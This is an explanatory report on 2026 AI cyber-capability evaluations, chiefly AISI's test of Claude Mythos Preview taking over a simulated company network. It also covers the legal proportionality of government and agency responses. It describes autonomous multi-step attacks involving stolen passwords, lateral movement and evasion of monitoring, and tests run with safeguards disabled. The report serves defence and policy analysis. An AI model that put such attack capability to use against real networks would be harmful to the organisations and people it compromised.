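# How governments and organisations scale their responses to demonstrated AI attack capabilities

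## What a capability finding is and when a response is proportionate

A capability finding is a published result showing what an AI model can do under stated test conditions. Researchers have tested models for hacking skill since at least 2023, and for most of that time models managed only fragments of an attack. Then, in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It reported that the model, made by the American developer Anthropic, had taken over a simulated company network. This was an autonomous attack, meaning the model planned and carried it out from start to finish without human help.

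Between then and December 2026, security agencies, the US government and the developers themselves responded to a series of such findings. Some published advice, and others withheld a model from the public. Whether a response was proportionate depends on what the test measured and on what "proportionate" means, a question lawyers have worked on for much longer than anyone has tested AI models.

### How a network attack proceeds

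An intruder rarely gets what they want in one move. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, described four stages in *Common cyber attacks* (2016):

- **Survey.** The attacker studies the target, from staff profiles on LinkedIn to scans for exposed services.
- **Delivery.** The attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, for instance by emailing a malicious link.
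- **Breach.** The attacker exploits the weakness and gains unauthorised access.
- **Affect.** The attacker does what they came to do, such as stealing designs, redirecting payments or deleting systems.

Much of the work happens in that last stage. An attacker who controls one employee's laptop usually needs access to a different system, so they take over accounts, look for an administrator's password and move from machine to machine (called lateral movement). They also try to avoid setting off security monitoring.

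The defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack more finely, into seven stages from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses these stages to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or expertise. Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about can take an expert months, so a model that does it quickly and at little expense changes who is able to attack. A model that speeds up a step that was already quick and inexpensive changes rather little, even if it scores highly.

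### Puzzles and ranges

The older kind of test is a "capture the flag" challenge, a puzzle in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained target to retrieve a hidden string of text. Each puzzle tests one or a few skills, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a website.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can try attacks safely. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a route of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, in which the model must steal passwords, move between machines and finally extract data from a protected database.

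Models that do well on puzzles do not necessarily do as well on ranges. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested leading models on 1,148 automatically built ranges and found that they were substantially better at the initial break-in than at sustaining an attack across many machines. AISI found tentative evidence of a similar difference in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On puzzles, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a rival released four months earlier, but on the range The Last Ones it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it is based on few ranges. AISI also could not tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

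Models are also nearing the maximum score on puzzle-style tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular found that the OpenAI model averaged 100% success on isolated challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evasion, or staying unnoticed, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion score may be more informative, since a real intruder has to get past people who are watching.

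Ranges have limitations too. AISI's start after the intruder has gained a foothold, so they don't test whether a model can break in. Most have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Ranges also vary in difficulty. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concerns one with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way through, so success there means more than success on The Last Ones.

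Findings also depend on the testers' cap on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. AISI says results under this cap understate what models can do. A finding can therefore understate capability because of the cap and overstate it because nobody was defending, and the two errors may not cancel out.

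### Capability, access, intent and harm

In a test, the evaluator supplies nearly everything an attack needs except the skill. AISI's staff directed Mythos Preview to attack and connected it to the target network, and for the Zero Energy test AISI used models with their safeguards disabled. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will do for its users. A capability finding is therefore evidence of a model's skill, while access, intent and harm each require separate evidence.

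*Access* means who can use the model and on what terms. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Access also depends on price. A range run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 on two closed Anthropic models, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

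No hacking test measures an attacker's intent. The NCSC white paper lists attackers who want money, commercial secrets, political effect or a challenge, and it describes harm as depending on capability, motivation and opportunity together. A defending organisation controls only the opportunity, which it can reduce by having fewer weaknesses to exploit. This largely explains why official advice keeps focusing on software updates and passwords, whatever the latest test has found.

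*Harm* is the hardest to see in time. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses and 28% of charities reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The survey counts only what organisations noticed and were willing to report, and a surge would show up late because the survey covers the past year. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. Yet *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not so far observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The harm may still have been on its way, or defenders may have been using the same tools to find and patch flaws first (a patch is a software update that closes a security flaw). The figures available in November were not enough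 to tell which explanation was right.

A test score alone is therefore not enough to decide on a response. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company cannot tell from a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle whether to buy protection against reverse engineering or rewrite its incident plans.

### Proportionality in law

A proportionate response suits the risk shown, goes no further than needed and does less harm than it prevents. The idea comes from a doctrine that courts use to review official measures that restrict people's rights or business. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) gives the standard European wording of the test, from a 1990 case about a ban on farm hormones. The measure must be suitable for its aim. It must also be necessary, so an authority with several suitable measures has to choose the least onerous. Finally, its disadvantages must not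 be excessive for what it achieves. British courts first ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right at all.

*Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) shows how the test applies to a security measure. In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered the entire financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four. The majority held that the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank when the risk came with international banking in general and comparable banks posed the same risk. The minority thought the Treasury deserved wide latitude and had good reasons for leaving the other banks alone. The court also held, by six to three, that the Treasury should have warned the bank and heard its side before making the order.

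An order against one developer's model, at a time when rival models score about as well, would invite the same objection.

The necessity step is easier to satisfy than its name suggests. The whole court approved Lord Reed's statement of the test, and he cited an American judge's remark that any judge with some imagination can think of a slightly less drastic measure. A less drastic alternative counts only if it does not unacceptably compromise the aim. So advice to install patches makes a restriction on a model unnecessary only if the advice would achieve the aim roughly as well.

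### The precautionary principle, and where it pulls away

Weighing a measure against the harm it averts requires an estimate of that harm. The precautionary principle is for cases where nobody can make that estimate with confidence. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the EU would apply the principle. It dealt with the environment and human, animal and plant health, so applying it to network security is an analogy with no legal force.

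The Commission required two things before anyone invokes the principle. Someone must have identified potentially dangerous effects, and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, must have failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure must then meet six conditions:

1. It is proportional to the level of protection the authority has chosen. Zero risk is not a legitimate target. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
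2. It treats comparable situations alike.
3. It is consistent with measures already in place in similar areas.
4. It rests on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including costs that are not economic.
5. It stays open to review as new evidence arrives.
6. It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

A producer may have to prove that a product is safe, though the EU's official summary, *The precautionary principle* (EUR-Lex), says authorities must examine this case by case. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found no universally accepted definition of the principle and no agreement among experts on how to decide when precaution is warranted.

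Since proportionality is one of the Commission's own conditions, the two ideas should not conflict. But they differ on who bears the doubt when evidence is missing. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Sumption wanted an "exacting analysis" of the facts offered in defence of the measure, and under that standard missing evidence weakens the government's case. The Commission, by contrast, holds that the absence of proof of cause and effect should not be used to justify inaction.

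Suppose a model has beaten an undefended cyber range, nobody knows how it would fare against a defended network, and attacks have not visibly increased. Advice to install patches would be proportionate on either a strict or a precautionary reading, because it imposes little burden and is useful anyway. An order to withhold the model from everyone would be hard to justify on a strict reading, because its benefit is unknown and it would burden every legitimate user, including defenders who would have used the model to find flaws in their own systems. A precautionary reading could allow the order temporarily, provided that somebody builds a defended range and tests the model on it.

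The precautionary argument looks strongest for open-weight release, which AISI says creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when a model has dangerous capabilities. Waiting for better evidence before restricting such a release amounts to allowing it. Waiting is less risky with a closed model because the developer can still tighten access later. Courts also do not always hold governments to the strict reading of proportionality. The UK Human Rights Blog notes that fairly unconvincing evidence has been enough to uphold tobacco restrictions on public health grounds. It is unclear whether judges would treat a network attack more like tobacco or more like the Iranian bank case.

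### Who can respond, and with what force

| Responder | What it controls | Usual instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, such as AISI | Tests and the publication of results | Capability findings, with no power to compel |
| Security agency, such as the NCSC | Official technical guidance | Warnings and advice |
| Sector regulator, such as a bank supervisor | The firms it supervises | Expectations, and rules where statute allows |
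| Legislature, or ministers using powers it has granted | The law | Binding duties, restrictions on models |
| Developer | The model and who may use it | Safeguards, limited access, delayed release |
| Defending organisation | Its own systems | Patches, access controls, monitoring |

Responses vary in force, independently of who makes them. *Advice* carries no penalty for those who ignore it. The NCSC's blog post of 1 December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is advice despite its title. Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate for basic security controls, is also generally voluntary. An *expectation* is a regulator's statement of what it will look for when it examines firms, and a firm that does otherwise should be ready to explain why. A *binding duty* carries a legal penalty for those who breach it. *Restriction of the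 model* aims to hinder attackers by limiting what people can obtain, and it can be voluntary or compulsory.

Voluntary restriction often depends on a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which a developer or government commits to act. OpenAI has published such thresholds since December 2023. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI both wrote this definition and judges whether a model meets it.

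The legal tests described above largely do not apply to advice. The European Commission counted informing the public and funding research as possible precautionary responses, and noted that a response need not have legal effects that a court can review. An agency can therefore publish advice without defending it before a judge, which lets it act quickly but also makes the advice easy to disregard.

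Four questions allow a comparison of cases as different as a blog post and an executive order:

1. **What did the test or incident show?** The answer has to include the conditions: the target, the budget, the safeguards and any human help.
2. **What did it not show?** Usually this means performance against active defenders, or anything about access, intent and harm.
3. **Who asked what of whom?** A request to patch faster lands on thousands of organisations, and a request to withhold a model lands on one.
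4. **How binding was it?** The test here is what happens to someone who says no.

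## The April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview and the advice of security agencies

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. AISI also tested the model, and by 15 April British ministers were citing the results in an open letter to business leaders. Agencies in Australia, Singapore and New Zealand published their own advice at about the same time.

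### What the model did

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level puzzles. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens. AISI described this as continued improvement and used the word "significant" only for the model's results on simulated attacks.

The main simulated attack was The Last Ones, the 32-step takeover of a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

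Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts, which might reflect a better model or luck. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-IT part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill against industrial systems.

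AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools. A success rate of three in ten would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but much less useful if each failure risks discovery.

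Others thought this gap was large. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that evaluators were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the research institute RAND argued in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that assessments now probably need active defenders, even though such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

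Some sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview was special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. AISI's May results support them on The Last Ones, which GPT-5.5 also finished in three of ten attempts. This weakens the case for treating Anthropic's model as uniquely dangerous, but it is hardly comforting for a security agency, because it means two companies had built such a model within weeks of each other.

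### How officials described the result

On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They described Mythos as "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed before. A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, so a telecoms company that received both letters would have read conflicting descriptions of the same test.

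Each description fits part of the evidence, since Mythos Preview improved moderately on puzzles and a good deal on The Last Ones. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, gave a better description in its advice of 30 April. It wrote that the model was the first to chain individual tasks into a complete intrusion, though it was not dramatically better at the tasks themselves.

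Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that, by AISI's assessment, the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's measurement was narrower, covering only how long human experts would take on the puzzle-style tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months.

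The February figure is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is less reliable for the longest tasks, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and had timed human experts on few of them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not use them to measure its limit. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

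The ministers' doubling time of four months was close to AISI's figure and may even have understated the newest models' progress. But it applied to the length of tasks a model can finish, and a reader of the letter could easily have wrongly concluded that the damage a model can do was doubling at the same rate.

### What Britain advised

In the report of its test, AISI recommended regular security updates, robust access controls, secure configuration and comprehensive logging, and it pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials. The ministers were more explicit that nothing in the advice was new. Organisations should take "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats", they wrote, and they set out three steps:

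1. Discuss cyber risk at board level, regularly, and rehearse the response to a serious incident.
2. Get certified under Cyber Essentials and build its requirements into supply chains. Large organisations should also use the NCSC's more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.
3. Follow NCSC advice and join Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks on them.

The trade association techUK welcomed the letter's concern. It wrote that AI's potential to transform security was not new, but that the speed and scale of finding flaws had changed (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

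The government did more than repeat basic security advice. On 30 March, before the Mythos announcement, AISI and the NCSC published a joint post on using AI for defence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, they suggested using it to scan for misconfigured systems, sort through security alerts, and take some actions automatically, such as isolating a suspicious process. A week after the open letter, according to the UK government, Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help build systems that would automatically find and fix flaws in critical networks. The May newsletter of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) listed £90 million of new funding for cyber resilience and a Cyber Resilience Pledge, whose signatories promise, among other things, to check whether their suppliers hold Cyber Essentials.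 These measures might matter a good deal in time, but none of them gave an ordinary company anything different to do in April.

The NCSC's next warning, on 1 May, was more specific. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates. According to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*, he argued that software makers had for years put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Skilled people using AI could now find and exploit the accumulated flaws quickly, so suppliers would have to fix a great many of them in a short time. In an early example, the browser maker Mozilla fixed in a single release of Firefox 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Claude model had found 22.

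Whitehouse asked organisations to start with whatever they expose to the internet and work inwards. They should turn on automatic updates where they can, and plan for frequent updates at scale where they can't, accepting some disruption. They need to replace old systems that no longer receive fixes, or bring them back into support. He also wrote that patching alone would not solve the problem, and again recommended Cyber Essentials.

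The patch wave warning concerns models that discover flaws in software. AISI's range, The Last Ones, instead tests what a model does after it is inside a network. Faster patching only partly addresses attacks at that stage.

### What Cyber Essentials requires

Since British officials kept returning to Cyber Essentials, much depends on what is in it. The version in force since April 2026, which the NCSC set out in *Cyber Essentials* (2026), has five controls:

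- **Firewalls.** A firewall must protect every device, either at the network's boundary or on the device itself, and block unauthenticated incoming connections by default.
- **Secure configuration.** The organisation removes accounts and software it doesn't need and changes default passwords.
- **Security updates.** The organisation installs a fix within 14 days of release if the flaw is critical or high-risk, meaning 7 or above on a standard ten-point severity scale. The NCSC recommends the same deadline for all other fixes but does not require it.
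- **User access control.** Administrators use separate accounts for administrative work. Users log in with multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, wherever it is available and always for cloud services.
- **Malware protection.** Each device runs anti-malware software or accepts only approved applications.

An organisation seeking the basic Cyber Essentials certificate assesses itself, and a certification body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of the organisation's systems.

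The Cyber Essentials rules became stricter in April 2026. According to TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials' new rules*, an organisation now fails automatically if it misses the 14-day deadline or leaves multi-factor authentication off a cloud service that offers it. The timing was a coincidence, since the NCSC published the revised requirements in November 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to *Important Update*, a notice from IASME, the company that runs the scheme.

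Cyber Essentials has no control for logging or monitoring, although AISI recommended comprehensive logging. Kendall and Jarvis named missing backups among the simple weaknesses behind most successful attacks, then recommended Cyber Essentials, whose rules state that backing up data "is not a technical requirement". The NCSC highly recommends backups, and the new version of the scheme gives them more emphasis, but an organisation could follow the letter's second step in full and still have no copy of its data. A parliamentary question of 13 April asked the government to bring the scheme into line with insurers' standards, starting with backups. In *Cybersecurity* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government was engaging insurers and brokers to encourage conversations about cyber risk and good hygiene.

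### Who holds it, and whether it works

Certification bodies issued 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, about a fifth more than the year before, and 15,185 of the holders went on to Plus. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares the government's counts with the number of businesses that have employees and puts coverage at about 3.3%. Coverage is 52% among firms with 250 or more employees and 1.4% among those with fewer than ten. CyberSmart sells certification, but it published its full calculation and warns that the percentages are slightly high because one organisation can hold several certificates. Coverage looks much lower if the comparison includes self-employed people, and The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put it below 1% on that basis in 2024.

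More firms follow the controls than hold the certificate. In a 2023 government survey that did not check respondents' answers, a fifth of all businesses and 61% of large ones reported having all five controls in place.

The evidence that the controls work is encouraging but mostly indirect. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) relies on two technical studies by Such and colleagues. In 2015 they analysed 200 flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet and judged that the five controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019 they studied 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 flaws that applied to at least one of them. The controls fully dealt with 69% of these flaws and partly dealt with another 29%.

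Both studies count flaws, and neither shows how many attacks the controls prevented. Pye Tait Consulting did not try to measure this, because attacks on any one organisation may be rare and victims often keep quiet about them. It instead surveyed certificate holders, 82% of whom were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. It cautioned that the sample was not random and that firms that seek certification may be more careful to begin with.

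In a speech marking the tenth anniversary of Cyber Essentials, which the UK government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certificate holders were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that this proved the scheme effective. The difference is large enough that the scheme's controls probably explain some of it. But without a comparison between similar firms, nobody can separate the effect of the controls from that of careful management.

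The larger difficulty in applying these studies to AI-driven attacks is the kind of attacker they considered. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) concluded that the controls work well against the threats they were meant for, which are attackers who exploit flaws remotely with "commodity-level tools". A model that anyone can rent is arguably such a tool. But if it can also find flaws that have no fix yet, a rule about installing fixes won't stop it from getting in through them, and the outcome depends on how well the rest of the network resists the attack.

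### What other countries advised

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was the first to respond, telling organisations on 9 April to adopt a "patch every day" mentality. It suggested applying all fixes, whatever their severity rating, because attackers can chain several minor flaws into a serious one and the people who assign the ratings may not keep up with the rate of discovery. Cyber Essentials, by contrast, sets a two-week deadline, and only for serious flaws.

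In its second notice, on 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors will trail the leading models by many months. It reasoned that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws with inexpensive open-weight models, and that running costs were falling. This evidence covers only finding flaws, which is one part of an attack. AISI later put one leading open-weight model nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. That is arguably still "many months", but it makes little difference to an organisation that takes a year to replace an old system.

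The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on the same day as the British ministers' letter. It advised organisations to immediately fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems, revoke dormant accounts, and find any exposed test systems, disconnecting those to which they could not control access. Over the longer term, the agency wanted organisations to divide their networks into segments, so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, and to monitor continuously for unusual behaviour. It gave this advice even though it said there was no indication of misuse so far.

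New Zealand's NCSC gave gentler advice on 23 April in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). It gave senior leaders questions to ask their security teams, such as how they would cope if they had to patch more often, and said that effective controls remained the best defence. By 18 June its tone had changed, and in *Frontier AI* (2026) it told organisations to assume that they will be compromised, because some previously unknown flaws would be hard to prevent or detect and there would be less time to patch known ones.

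Four days later the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning. They expected leading models to exceed the industry's expectations and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They did not explain how they arrived at this timeline, and CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that they cited no classified sources. CyberScoop also took them to mean that advanced hacking tools would be broadly available to the public within the year, which goes further than the agencies' text. The agencies wrote that the practical actions they recommended "are not new, but are now urgent".

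| Date (2026) | Issuer | On patching | On an intruder already inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Australian Signals Directorate | Daily mentality, all severities | Segment networks, assume a breach |
| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis | As in Cyber Essentials | Rehearse the response |
| 15 April | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Serious flaws on exposed systems at once, then faster cycles | Segment networks, monitor continuously |
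| 23 April | New Zealand's NCSC | Frequently, exposed systems first | Segment networks, monitor for compromise |
| 1 May | NCSC, in Computer Weekly | Faster, more often, automatic where possible | Reduce the impact of breaches through the basics |
| 18 June | New Zealand's NCSC | Frequent and timely | Assume compromise, monitor, plan the response |
| 22 June | Five Eyes | Accelerate | Assume breaches, contain them fast |

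All of them recommended patching and access control. In their letter, the ministers asked businesses to do the least inside their networks, but they were writing to businesses of every size, and many small firms would be unable to follow Singapore's longer list.

### Did the advice fit the finding?

The complaint is that ministers told businesses that attack capability was doubling every four months, and then told them to do what they should have been doing already. The Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) made a similar point on 22 May: "The advice hasn't changed, but the urgency has." It predicted that firms seeking Cyber Essentials would find their patching process unable to handle the volume of updates. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells products in this area, told Computer Weekly that rapid updates were necessary but that organisations also had to limit the damage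 from flaws they had not yet patched. Even the Australian Signals Directorate, which defended the fundamentals, wrote that the new age of AI would require more than getting them right.

Security agencies base their advice on how attacks succeed. Cyber Essentials grew out of an investigation by a forerunner of the NCSC into attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but did not use cutting-edge techniques, and one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The NCSC says that "even sophisticated attackers exploit basic vulnerabilities". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes a similar advisory from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which told government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". Digital Watch's *Australia's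 ASIC urges cyber resilience as frontier AI raises risk* reports that Commissioner Constant of ASIC, the country's financial markets regulator, said the principles of managing cyber risk remained the same.

AISI's result is consistent with this reply, since the network that Mythos Preview compromised had weak security. Mozilla also found that the model discovered more flaws but no new kinds. If AI attackers exploit the same weaknesses as human attackers, removing those weaknesses should hinder both.

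But AISI did not report a run against the same network with the five controls in place, so nobody knew how much they would have hindered the model. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that Mythos Preview frequently failed where testers had introduced segmentation or more complex environments, particularly between office systems and operational technology, and had needed extra guidance from people. It concluded from this that existing controls remain an "effective friction". AISI did not go that far in its published report. It wrote that the model got stuck in the office-IT part of Cooling Tower, and warned against reading much into the failure. Within weeks a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower too.

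The Cyber Essentials controls address only part of the attack in The Last Ones. Separate administrator accounts and multi-factor authentication make the passwords that a model steals less useful, and patches remove some of the flaws it would use on the way. The firewall rule helps less, because a firewall at the network's boundary can satisfy it without hindering movement between the machines inside. Cyber Essentials does not require segmentation, which would limit how far the intruder gets, or monitoring, which would give defenders a chance to notice the attack. Singapore and New Zealand recommended both in April, and their advice fits the range result better than the British ministers' advice did.

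The complaint is strongest on speed. The NCSC defends the 14-day deadline by saying that anything longer would be a serious risk and anything shorter "may not be practical". Singapore's agency warned that AI-powered attacks can exploit newly disclosed flaws within hours of publication. If that is right, an organisation can meet the British standard and still be exposed for most of two weeks. The NCSC's warning of 1 May asked for faster patching, but the certificate did not change. But a small firm that cannot meet a shorter deadline may give up on certification and lose the other four controls as well.

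How well the advice fits also depends on who receives it. For a company of eight people with no security staff, Cyber Essentials is probably close to the right thing to ask for, and it would cost little even if AI-driven attacks never came. Under the legal test of proportionality, the advice is clearly not excessive, but it does less well on suitability because it achieves nothing in organisations that ignore it.

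The early figures do not suggest that the letter led many more firms to seek certification. According to counts that CyberSmart reproduces, first-time certificates rose 30% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from 2,507 to 3,271. In the second quarter, which began two weeks before the letter, the year-on-year rise was 29%, from 2,470 to 3,187. Some firms that decided to act in April would not have finished by June, and the stricter rules may have held others back.

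## Warnings to banks and the US executive order of June 2026

American officials responded to Mythos Preview sooner than the British ministers did, starting with banks. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest US banks at the Treasury. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models. By mid-October the administration had not published the rules for that review.

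### The meeting with the banks

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those Bessent and Powell summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. The two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting in a television interview.

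Bloomberg does not mention a deadline or any specific measure the banks had to take. This was formally advice, though a bank would be unwise to ignore advice from its own supervisor.

The public evidence that day came mainly from Anthropic, which had stated that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In one example, the company's security team compromised a browser so that an attacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. None of the examples involved breaking into a bank's own systems.

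Finance came first partly because trouble at one major bank could spread through the financial system. All the banks at the meeting are considered "systemically important" for this reason. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, publishes a global list of such banks every year. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign of concern about the whole system, and did not connect it with the administration's separate quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

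Regulators could also follow up. The Federal Reserve's examiners already know how banks operate, and few other industries have supervisors who know them so well. Regulators require banks to hold some capital against operational risks, including cyber attacks. Many of the executives happened to be in Washington already for a meeting of their trade association.

Banks getting the first warning is poor evidence that they were in the most danger. Large banks are probably among the better defended organisations in the country, and JPMorgan Chase already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing.

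Other central banks followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April. The Telegraph reported that the Bank of England would meet senior bank and insurance executives to discuss how they were preparing.

### How the order became voluntary

Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". For a few weeks, the government looked as though it might claim a lasting say over releases. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says Hassett suggested a licensing scheme like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Technology companies and others in the White House objected.

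The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May already made sharing models with the government voluntary, but the White House called off the ceremony at the last minute. Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the order he signed on 2 June gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

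The private warning to a few banks came with no delay after Anthropic's announcement, but formal policy took 56 days, when Trump signed the executive order.

### What the order asks of government agencies

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers the defence of computer systems first and then access to models. Its mandatory requirements apply only to federal bodies.

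The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 30 days to issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow, to speed up the defence of those agencies' systems. The order did not specify what the directives should require. The Secretary of War and the Committee on National Security Systems had the same 30 days to prioritise the defence of military and national security systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". Such loose wording would make it hard to show whether anyone had met the deadline.

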